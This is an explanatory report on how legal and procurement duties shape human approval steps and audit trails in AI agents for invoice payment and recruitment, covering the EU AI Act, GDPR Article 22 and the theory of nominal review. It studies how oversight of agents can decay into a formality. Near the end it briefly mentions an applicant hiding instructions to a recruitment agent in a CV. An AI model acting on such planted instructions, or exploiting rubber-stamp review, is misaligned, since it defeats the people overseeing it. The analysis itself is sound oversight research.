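# Do compliance and procurement demands keep human approval and audit trails in AI agents?

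## How a company's legal duties turn into approval steps and logs in AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. A language model chooses each action in turn, such as opening an email, searching a database, filling in a form or sending a payment. Many of the companies that buy agents are subject to laws, financial controls and sector rules that predate the technology, and they commonly ask suppliers for two features, approval steps and audit trails. At an approval step, the agent stops until a person allows or refuses the next action. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of what the agent did, on whose authority, with what inputs and with whose approval. Both support human oversight, which is any arrangement that lets people understand, monitor, correct or stop a system.

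The demand looks strong at present. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 75% of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. However, naming a requirement in a survey takes little effort, while an approval step takes up a person's time on every action it covers and makes the agent wait. A reviewer who has allowed a thousand harmless payments may also approve the next one without really examining it, which is known as nominal review. Companies can therefore keep demanding approval steps after those steps have stopped being useful.

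### An agent that pays invoices

A manufacturer might use an agent in accounts payable, the department that receives and pays suppliers' invoices. When an invoice arrives by email as a PDF, the agent reads it and looks for the supplier in the company's records, creating a new record if it finds none. It then decides which account to charge and pays the invoice. SAP, the German business-software company, offers an agent of this kind that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments.

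Kaptein and colleagues call such a sequence an execution path. The model chooses each step as it goes, so two runs of the same task may take different paths, and steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose an email asks the company to update a supplier's bank details. The agent does so on Monday, and on Thursday it pays a genuine invoice into the new account, which belongs to a fraudster. The payment looks normal unless somebody connects it with Monday's change.

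A company could require approval before the agent creates or changes a supplier record, before it turns a draft into an invoice in the books, before money leaves the company, or only where something looks odd. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, which documents an agent for the company's Business Central accounting software, lists eleven steps from email to invoice, four of which involve a human supervisor. The supervisor looks at the incoming email, helps if the agent cannot identify the supplier, checks any new supplier record the agent has made, and reviews the draft invoice. The agent prepares invoices but does not pay them. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* classes creating a supplier and converting a draft into an invoice as high-risk actions that require human approval.

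Its rival Oracle uses approval by exception, which requires far less work from staff. Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes software that checks each new invoice for anomalies and halts any it flags until a person cancels the invoice, corrects it or overrides the flag. Unflagged invoices continue through validation and towards payment.

Whatever the design, each action should leave an entry in the audit trail. An entry for the imaginary manufacturer might record the following events. At 10:42:07 on 3 March the agent, under its own user name, proposed to pay $8,250 to a paper supplier. Its inputs were invoice 4471, the matching order and the bank details on file. The system applied a company rule that payments above $5,000 need approval. It showed the request to a named clerk at 10:42:09, the clerk pressed "approve" at 10:42:11, and the payment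 went out.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building regulatory obligations into agents, sets a test for such records. For every action, an auditor should be able to determine which constraints applied, where the system evaluated them, what the outcome was and what response followed. The entry above passes this test, even though the approval came two seconds after the request, which is good evidence that nobody read the invoice.

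Commercial products already supply much of this record. Microsoft's agent has its own user identity, which separates its actions from those of staff, and Microsoft describes a timeline for each task that includes both human and agent steps. Microsoft keeps the full prompts and responses for only 20 days, because it stores them to help with support requests. An auditor working a year later would probably have to rely on the timeline and the user identities.

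A person can oversee an agent by approving each action, or by monitoring it as it works and stopping it if necessary. Microsoft, for example, lets users stop a task at any point. A person can also review the records afterwards and correct any mistakes. Timing matters a great deal for payments. Approval can prevent a wrong transfer, but someone has to make a decision every time. Monitoring requires no decision on ordinary payments, but someone has to notice a wrong one before the money has gone. Later review can be done at a convenient time and cover only a sample, but by then the company can only try to recover its loss and prevent another.

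Besanson's design places software controls at the same moments, with a gate before the action, a monitor during it and an auditor after it. A fourth component passes difficult cases to a person, whose time to respond depends on how long the action can still be undone.

### The route from duty to feature

Several steps separate the clerk's "approve" button from any statute. The law states a duty in general terms, for instance that a company keep effective control over its spending, or that people be able to oversee an AI system. The company's lawyers, finance staff and internal auditors then turn the duty into policy. Much of that policy consists of internal controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud. At the manufacturer, a second person must approve every payment above $5,000 and every new supplier.

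When the manufacturer buys an agent, its purchasing department turns the policy into requirements for suppliers, such as holding a payment until someone approves it and letting the company export the log. The buyer may also want an attestation, an independent auditor's signed opinion on whether the supplier's controls match its description of them. A supplier that gets the same request from many customers builds the feature once and ships it to all of them, including those not legally required to use it.

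Some duties apply directly to the supplier. The EU AI Act sets obligations for both the provider, the company that supplies an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The strictest obligations concern high-risk systems, which are used for purposes that the Act lists as needing strict safeguards, such as hiring or credit scoring.

Microsoft's handling of new suppliers shows how an auditor's expectation became a common company practice and then a default setting in an agent. When the agent creates a supplier record, it leaves the record blocked, and nobody can process invoices against it until a person lifts the block. Microsoft explains that companies usually approve a new supplier and its bank account by contacting the supplier and phoning back its finance department, and that in many places a successful audit requires this. The agent has no feature for approving suppliers,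 so the customer still has to make the phone call.

Software can also automate part of this conversion. Oracle's customers can type in their standard operating procedures, the written instructions that staff follow, and an assistant converts them into system rules and anomaly checks. Besanson proposes starting with a clause in a statute or contract and compiling it into a declared constraint, then into a check that runs while the agent works. In a simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 random seeds, this design let through no violations of its hard constraints as long as the checks were exact. When Besanson made the checks noisy or let enforcement fail, violations occurred in proportion to those errors. The simulation tests the mechanism under controlled assumptions and does not estimate how well it would work in a real purchasing department. Besanson also states that a system can conform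 perfectly to its specification and still break the law, because the specification may misstate what the regulator meant.

That last danger is present at every stage from legal duty to product. The duty requires effective control, and the company's policy turns this into approval by a second person. The company then requires its supplier's product to support approval, and the supplier complies by adding a stop and a button. Each version is easier to verify than the one before, but the later documents lose the original purpose because none of them states what share of bad payments the approver should catch.

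### Will the demand last?

One expectation is that compliance demands will keep human approval and audit trails in AI agents, because a regulated buyer cannot drop a legal duty when a faster product comes along. An agent that makes payments without asking saves a manufacturer some wages but exposes it to a failed audit or a fine. A supplier that wants banks, hospitals and listed companies as customers has to offer approval and logging, even if its other customers care little about them. Since the duty also binds competitors in the same market, a company doesn't give them an advantage by obeying it.

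*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect that competition may erode human oversight even where the law requires it. Its argument concerns society as a whole. It holds that the economy, culture and the state have broadly served human interests in large part because they could not run without human labour and thought. Once machines do the work better, people could lose their influence over all three, even if AI never suddenly seizes power. In the economy, this would happen through competition between firms. AI systems work without rest, can be copied for the price of the computing, and in time will make better and faster decisions about investment and supply. A company that keeps strict human oversight then falls behind those that cede control, possibly until it can no longer compete. Close supervision may fail in any case, because the work becomes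 too fast, too large and too complex for people to follow. Kulveit and colleagues consider legal mandates for human oversight as one remedy, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and companies may delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that hold to the rules may lose ground to countries that do not, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence the rules themselves.

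This argument reasons from incentives and has no data on companies that kept oversight and lost. It also assumes that AI keeps advancing without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that gradual scenarios generally make this assumption.

Some of the pressure nonetheless shows in how suppliers of payables software advertise. *AP just became autonomous*, the October 2025 announcement of invoice agents from the American finance-software company Ramp, claims as a selling point that an invoice takes seven times fewer clicks than in the rival product BILL. It says that the people who approve invoices "skim". Ramp's agents had made 90,000 recommendations about approvals, and customers had accepted 90% of them. These are the company's own figures, and the acceptance rate is hard to interpret because it could come from careful approvers with a good adviser or from approvers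 who mostly agree without reading. With its 2026 release, Ramp set the goal of "zero-touch" payables, while its agent attaches an explanation to every field it fills in. Microsoft also intends to make some of its agent's review steps optional eventually. These products are reducing approval while keeping fuller records. This shows that suppliers see a market for less approval, not that regulated customers have given it up.

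When a law binds every company in a market, companies that comply lose nothing to rivals that spend the same on compliance. They lose business to companies outside the law's reach and to companies that satisfy the law for less. The cheapest way to satisfy a requirement for human approval is to keep the approval step but have staff approve requests without reading them.

### Decoupling

Organisation theorists call it decoupling when a formal procedure stays in place but the actual work goes on without regard to it. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. In one of their examples, a No Smoking sign protects an employer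 from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

Such procedures often conflict with efficiency. If an organisation closely inspected whether its staff followed them, it would mainly be publicising its own inconsistency. It therefore keeps the procedure, lets people get the work done informally, and assumes that everyone is acting in good faith. It also keeps inspection to a minimum or makes it ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies tend to cooperate by accepting the formal credentials at face value, because this makes for a steadier relationship than checking up.

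If Meyer and Rowan are right, a legal duty can keep the approval step in the product while competition reduces it to a formality.

They did not regard decoupling as fraud or take a position on whether it leaves society worse off overall. Many of their examples are schools, hospitals and public agencies, whose results are hard to appraise. Where customers can judge the output easily, they expected closer inspection and more emphasis on efficiency. A wrongly paid invoice is fairly easy to recognise once it turns up, but in 1977 it was almost impossible to observe how closely the clerk had checked it before approving it. Logs that time-stamp every click now make this easier to observe, if someone reviews them.

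Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, which they consider more prevalent and more consequential. In a means-ends gap, the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. At the manufacturer, for example, a conscientious clerk studies Thursday's payment request for half a minute and approves it, because the screen doesn't show that the bank details were changed on Monday.

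Kaptein and colleagues raise the same objection to human approval as a general safeguard. The agent's path may already contain a violation when it requests approval, and an attacker can lead it to that point through actions that each look innocuous. They also warn that a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review. They propose that software evaluate the whole path first, then ask a person for approval only in selected cases and show them the relevant context. Otherwise, organisations tend to face the problems Bromley and Powell describe. When the link between means and ends is unclear, attempts to monitor it make organisations more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and often divert resources from their core goals.

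### What an approval step is worth

Simple arithmetic shows when a company gains from real review and when it gains from the appearance of it. The daily value of an approval step to the company is

N·e·H·c + P − N·t·w

N is the number of actions a day that pass through the step, e is the share of them that are harmful, H is the harm each harmful action does, and c is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. Multiplying these four gives the harm prevented. P is the expected penalty the company avoids by having the step. It includes fines, failed audits and lost contracts, each weighted by its probability. The last term is the cost of the reviewers, where t is the time per review and w is the wage.

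The catch rate c affects only the harm prevented, while P depends on whether the approval step exists, at least while inspectors cannot tell one kind of review from another.

In an invented example, the manufacturer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day. One in 100,000 is harmful, or one every 50 days, and each harmful action costs $20,000, so without review the company should expect to lose $400 a day. Reviewers earn $60 an hour. P is $1,500 a day, about the expected daily loss from a 5.5% annual chance of losing $10 million. An attentive reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action and catches 60% of the harmful ones. A reviewer who clicks through spends 2 seconds and catches 5%. These catch rates are also invented, though measurements exist for coding agents.

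| Dollars per day | Attentive review | Clicking through |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (N·e·H·c) | 240 | 20 |
| Penalty avoided (P) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Reviewers' time (N·t·w) | 1,000 | 67 |
| Value of the step | 740 | 1,453 |
| Value if P were zero | −760 | −47 |

Without the risk of a penalty, reviewing an agent's actions costs the company more than it saves, whether reviewers read each request or just click through, so a company that considered only its costs would remove the approval step. The penalty makes both kinds of review worthwhile, but clicking through is worth almost twice as much to the company as reading. A legal duty can therefore sustain demand for the approval feature while rewarding companies for approving requests without reading them.

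Inspectors can make attentive review worth more to the company than clicking through. Let q be the probability that they recognise clicking through and refuse to give credit for it, and assume that they always give credit for attentive review. Clicking through is then worth 1,453 − 1,500·q dollars a day, which falls below the $740 for attentive review once q exceeds 713/1,500, or about 48%. If the company also had to pay a fine of $1,500 a day when caught, on top of losing the credit, the threshold would fall to about 24%.

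Careful review becomes harder to justify financially as the number of actions grows. Reading one request carefully costs 50 cents and prevents an average of 12 cents' worth of harm, so avoiding the penalty has to make up the remaining 38 cents per action. A penalty of $1,500 a day is enough for about 3,900 actions. Above that number, careful review is a net loss even under perfect inspection, unless the penalty rises with volume. Clicking through requests without reading them leaves a shortfall of only slightly more than 2 cents per action, so if inspectors never notice, it remains worthwhile up to about 64,000 actions a day.

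Approval by exception, where a person reviews only the actions that software flags, changes the calculation most. Suppose software flags 100 of the 2,000 daily actions, and those 100 include half of all the harmful ones. Reviewing them carefully costs $50 and prevents $120 of harm. The company gains $70 without counting any penalty, so it would keep this step even if no law required it. However, the other half of the harmful actions go through without human review, and a rule that requires a person to look at every action would still forbid the arrangement.

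The formula makes attentive review look better than it is, because it leaves out losses from delay and assumes a fixed catch rate. A reviewer is probably less likely to catch a problem on the thousandth request of the day than on the tenth.

An audit trail doesn't take comparable staff time, since the software writes it as the agent works. It affects the sum mainly through q. The entry for the paper supplier's $8,250 shows two seconds between request and approval, which is the evidence an inspector would need to withhold credit, but someone has to open the log and have a reason to care about the gap.

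## The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and logging

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires human oversight and logging for some AI agents and places duties on both providers and deployers. It does not generally require a person to approve an agent's actions. For high-risk systems, people must be able to understand, override and stop the system, the software must record events automatically, and companies must keep those records for at least six months. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no evidence yet of what overseers under the Act catch or miss.

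### What the provider must build in

Under the European Commission's online text of Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by the provider after the sale and by the deployer during use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other high-risk systems, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. The provider of a recruitment agent could therefore log every score and email without logging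 whether anyone looked at them.

Under Article 14, the main rule on human oversight, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build the measures into the product, specify some for the deployer to carry out, or both.

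Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

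These rules don't require a person to approve each action. A recruitment agent could in principle reject 900 applicants overnight without anyone's approval, as long as a recruiter could follow what it was doing, reverse any rejection and stop it.

Article 14 explicitly requires human approval for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Because this requirement is explicit, it is hard to read an unwritten one into the rule for all other systems. A provider may still conclude that approval is the proportionate measure for a particular action, such as sending a rejection.

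Under Article 19, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Microsoft stores prompts and responses for its invoice agent for 20 days, which would be too short if the agent were high-risk and those files counted as its logs.

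### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who can complain about the agent but cannot overrule it would lack the necessary authority. The article doesn't specify a qualification, set a maximum number of cases per person, or require overseers to be independent of the manager who wants the vacancy filled. It expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

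Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. They must report serious incidents immediately. Like providers, they must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers must inform people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

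Some deployers have been slow to recognise that these duties are theirs. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a consultant describes companies that regard compliance as the vendor's job and lack evidence of how they use, monitor and log their systems. The account is based on the consultant's own clients and does not show how common the problem is, but it suggests that some buyers ask for an oversight feature without planning who will use it.

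### Fines and inspections

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended Article 99 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a recruitment start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000. The 2026 amendment extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

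This difference affects how much review the risk of a fine can justify. Suppose a large company estimates a 1% chance each year of a €15 million fine. Avoiding that risk would be worth €150,000 a year, or 2,500 hours of review at €60 an hour. For the start-up, avoiding a 1% chance of its maximum fine would justify 25 hours a year.

No outside body has to check an AI recruitment agent's oversight features before the agent goes on sale. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, only biometric systems among the Act's listed uses currently involve outside assessment bodies. Providers of the other listed systems assess themselves, and market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards.

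For some agents this authority is the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. It supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. Its officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to retain data. An employer that buys such an agent from an unrelated supplier normally remains under national supervision. Whether the oversight works depends on both the software and the recruiters who oversee it, but a different authority may examine each.

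### Which corporate agents are covered

For most office agents, the Act's oversight rules apply only if the agent's intended purpose appears in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission interprets the employment entry broadly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), according to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. Generating suitability scores for job applicants counts as high-risk, even if a human recruiter makes the final decision. Decisions about promotion, pay and the allocation of shifts by past performance also count, but decisions about office space or lunch times are too minor. Credit checks count when they determine a person's access to essential services, such as a bank account or a mortgage.

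Most agents that companies commonly use for coding, invoicing and customer service fall outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but an agent can come under it if its tasks change.

| Use of the agent | High-risk? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | The agent only finds duplicate applications |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage | Yes | The agent only detects financial fraud |
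| Pricing life or health insurance for individuals | Yes | The agent prices car insurance instead |
| Writing and testing software | No | The agent also rates the company's programmers |
| Processing suppliers' invoices | No | The agent also ranks applicants for jobs in accounts payable |
| Answering customers' questions | No | The agent also decides whether customers qualify for a mortgage |

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. The law firm Freshfields explains that under the draft guidelines, human involvement is a requirement for systems that are already high-risk, and can only support an argument that the software's role is limited or preparatory. By contrast, a human decision can take a case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* gives examples of tasks that may qualify for an exemption,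 such as summarising documents, improving their formatting and detecting duplicates. A provider that relies on an exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

Agents sold for general use are harder to classify. If a provider presents its agent as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the marketing promoted such uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could bring providers and deployers of chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules.

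A provider could respond by building the required oversight into its general product, which would also give it to customers who have no legal need for it. A cheaper option is to state throughout its documents that the product is not for hiring or credit scoring. A customer that then turned the agent into a CV screener would take on the provider's legal duties. Under the amended Act, an original provider that has clearly ruled out such a conversion doesn't have to hand over documentation or help the customer comply. A buyer that plans to use the agent for hiring would therefore have good reason to settle this in the purchase contract.

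### A recruitment agent, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer with the invoice agent also buys a recruitment agent. The manufacturer advertises a job and receives 1,200 applications. The agent scores each CV for suitability, rejects the 900 lowest-scoring applicants by email and sends a ranked list of the other 300 to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview.

The system is high-risk because it filters and evaluates candidates. *Employment Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns employers not to assume that a human in the loop changes this. According to Freshfields, the draft guidelines assess combinations of agents as a whole, so the provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work among small agents, one to read, one to score and one to write emails.

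The provider has to design the agent's oversight measures and logs before selling it. The agent might show the recruiter which parts of a CV affected the score, let her change it, and include a control that stops all outgoing emails. Article 14 doesn't prescribe any of these designs, but a recruiter would struggle to interpret a score correctly without some indication of what affected it.

The manufacturer then assigns a recruiter to oversee the agent, trains her and gives her the authority to overrule it. The manufacturer also tells applicants that it uses the agent. If its own employees can apply for the job, it informs them and their representatives too.

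Once the agent is running, the manufacturer has to decide how much the recruiter reviews. At two minutes each, reading all 900 rejected applications takes 30 hours, while a 5% sample takes an hour and a half. She could also monitor the scores and open individual files only when a pattern looks odd. Article 14 permits any of these if it is commensurate with the risk. A wrongful rejection can deprive someone of a livelihood, which is a reason to demand more than a stop button. However, the article sets no minimum share of cases that a person must read.

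Suppose the recruiter notices that the agent gives low scores to applicants with career breaks, many of them mothers. She can correct individual scores and stop the agent. If the manufacturer has reason to think the agent presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider and the authority. But the recruiter's power to reverse a decision depends on timing. If the rejections went out overnight, she can still write to the applicants, but she can do little if someone else already has the job. Holding rejection emails for two days would give her time to intervene without requiring a decision from her in ordinary cases.

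Both companies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if another law or the system's purpose justifies it. Otherwise, the logs may no longer exist when an applicant complains in the eighth month.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026. The amendment, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the start to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation, such as safety components in lifts, it postponed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

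According to the introduction to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the EU postponed the rules because technical standards, guidance and the national enforcement authorities were late, and applying the rules on time would have raised compliance costs too much to justify keeping the date. The Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

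Critics reply that the delay harms the people affected by high-risk systems, such as job applicants, who have to wait another 16 months for protections that legislators had already agreed on. The lack of standards is also a better reason for delaying the logging rules than the oversight rules. A provider might reasonably want to know what a compliant log contains before building one, but an employer doesn't need a technical standard to train a recruiter and let her overrule the software.

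The amendment sets fixed dates, including 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems. The Commission had first proposed that these rules start a set time after the standards became available, with that date as the latest possible start, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Companies can now plan for a fixed date, but they may have to comply before the standards are finished.

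A provider that lawfully sells or puts into service even one copy of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The exemption covers "operators", which under the Act include deployers, so an employer that uses an exempt recruitment agent would apparently not have to comply with Article 26 either. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

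This gives suppliers a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design alone. That may be difficult for agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying language model, add tools or give an agent more freedom to act. Some of these changes would probably count as significant, though the amendment doesn't specify whether a new model alone would. A supplier that stops changing its agent to keep the exemption also gives up improvements that its competitors can offer.

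For now, the Act imposes no penalty for failing to oversee a recruitment agent, so any demand it creates today comes from buyers preparing for later. An employer signing a three-year contract in December 2026 would spend about two years under the new rules, unless its agent kept the exemption. That gives it a reason to ask for logs and override controls now, particularly if it expects the product to change. An article in the National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause in AI regulation. But a buyer that only wants to be ready by 2027 can ask for the features now and postpone hiring or training the people who would use them.

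### Unfinished standards and guidelines

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. Standards can matter more to suppliers than the wording of the law, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. This presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, so it does not yet apply to the draft.

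The final standard could make approval steps more or less common. If it recommended approval for certain actions, many providers would build it in to gain the presumption of conformity, even though Article 14 does not require it. If a stop button and a monitoring screen were enough to meet the standard, providers would have little legal reason to offer more. A standard could also require evidence that overseers detect errors, which neither article explicitly requires.

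The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete, because the drafts cover only which systems are high-risk. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission released them on 19 May 2026, having missed an initial deadline in February. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), expects a final version by the end of the year. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves, including Articles 12, 14 and 26. Until those appear, a company can tell with some confidence whether its recruitment agent needs oversight, but has much less guidance on how many of the agent's rejections a recruiter should read.

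### The dispute over agents

The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which is broad enough to cover agents. But Articles 12 and 14 do not mention agents, and the amendment left both articles unchanged. The amendment refers to "Agentic AI" only under "other emerging AI technologies", in a list of codes that describe the expertise of assessment bodies.

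Legal writers disagree about how well the rules on oversight fit such systems. Some find that Article 14(4) assumes behaviour that people can follow in real time. That is reasonable for software that calculates a credit score and then waits for a bank employee to use it, but an agent may search, write, send and update records before anyone has looked at its first result. If the manufacturer's recruitment agent takes 40 actions per applicant and finishes all 1,200 applications in an eight-hour night, it takes 100 actions a minute, which is too fast for a recruiter to know from watching when to press the stop button.

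The manufacturer could make the agent wait for approval before each action. At five seconds per action, the recruiter would spend about 67 hours approving 48,000 requests, most of them trivial. Opponents say that this complies with the wording of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. Although she could formally refuse any request, she would have little chance of noticing the few that mattered.

It may not satisfy even the literal wording of the Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively and specifically mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the employer to give overseers the necessary support, which could include enough time. In the employer's defence, Article 14 concerns what the design enables people to do, and the recruiter was able to refuse each request. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not apply yet.

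Others propose graded oversight, with more human involvement where an action is riskier or harder to undo. The recruitment agent might read CVs freely, leave a sample of its scores for later review, and wait for approval before rejecting anyone. This fits paragraph 3 well, which says that measures should be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context, and it resembles the proposal by Kaptein and colleagues to ask for approval only in selected cases. However, someone has to rank the actions correctly beforehand. They might rank reading a CV as harmless, even though an applicant could hide instructions to the agent in the document and so affect every later step.

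Another proposal moves much of the oversight to before the agent acts. People would test the agent, decide which tools it may use and set limits that software enforces at any speed, as in Besanson's design. For 48,000 actions a night, this is probably more effective than asking a person about each one. Advance approval can reduce how often people need to monitor and intervene, but it cannot replace their ability to do so, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use.

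These proposals would lead to different products. If authorities judge effectiveness by results, providers and deployers will need evidence that overseers catch errors, and an approval step that catches none will count against them. If authorities only require the right controls to be present, a stop button and a trained recruiter may be enough, even if she rarely uses the button. Graded oversight seems the most defensible reading for agents because it accounts for both the word "effectively" and the proportionality requirement. It would keep approval steps only for a few consequential actions.

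### Why a complete log may not show that oversight was possible

An audit trail could help settle whether a company's oversight was effective, but only if it records what the overseer did as well as what the agent did. If the recruitment agent's log contains every action, it might show that the agent scored an application at 31 out of 100 at 02:14:07, placed the applicant in the rejected group at 02:14:08, and sent the email at 02:14:09. An inspector could reconstruct exactly what happened, but the log would also suggest that nobody could have intervened, because the whole sequence took two seconds in the middle of the night.

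Such a log could still satisfy Article 12, whose requirements concern identifying risks and monitoring the system. To judge whether oversight was possible, an inspector would also need to know what the recruiter could see, when she could see it, how long she had before the action became difficult to reverse, and how many files she had to review. A 48-hour hold on rejections gives her enough time to review 45 files, but probably not 4,500.

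The agent's own explanations do not close this gap. A log might include an explanation, generated by the language model, that a candidate was rejected for "insufficient experience", but that explanation is another model output and may not describe what determined the score. A recruiter who relies on it could follow every recorded step and still misunderstand the system, although Article 14 requires that she be able to interpret its output correctly.

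Records of overrides are only partial evidence that a reviewer is checking the agent's decisions. If the recruiter reversed none of the 900 rejections, the agent may have performed well or she may not have looked. The manufacturer could measure directly how often she catches errors by adding a few fictitious applications with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many she corrects. The four articles do not explicitly require such a test, and a company that suspects its review is nominal has little reason to run one voluntarily.

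## Laws that stop applying when a human decides: GDPR Article 22 and New York City's hiring law

The manufacturer's recruitment agent stays on the EU AI Act's high-risk list even if a recruiter makes every final decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR and New York City's law on hiring software apply only when software makes a decision alone or dominates it, so a company can escape them by adding a person. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that human review helps determine whether a decision legally counts as "solely automated" and is also a compliance task in itself.

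This gives even nominal review a financial value. In the earlier formula for the value of an approval step, P was the expected penalty the step avoids. Here P also includes the cost of every notice, audit and appeal the company no longer has to provide. Clicking through the agent's 900 rejections at two seconds each takes the recruiter half an hour and costs $30 at $60 an hour. Reading them properly takes 30 hours and costs $1,800. An employer that only wants the exemption won't pay the extra $1,770 unless courts or inspectors would refuse to count the clicking as a human decision.

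### How courts have read "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a law firm's note, describes this as a prohibition with three exceptions. A company may fully automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the company must still let people obtain human intervention and contest the result, but it needs reviewers only for those who object.

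The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA replied that it had made no decision about her, because the bank decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

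Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, identifies two arguments in the judgment. The factual argument is that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, according to the German court that referred the case. The other argument concerns the right to an explanation. Under SCHUFA's reading, the agency would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, even though it would know how it had calculated the score. The bank could tell her little because it had not made the calculation.

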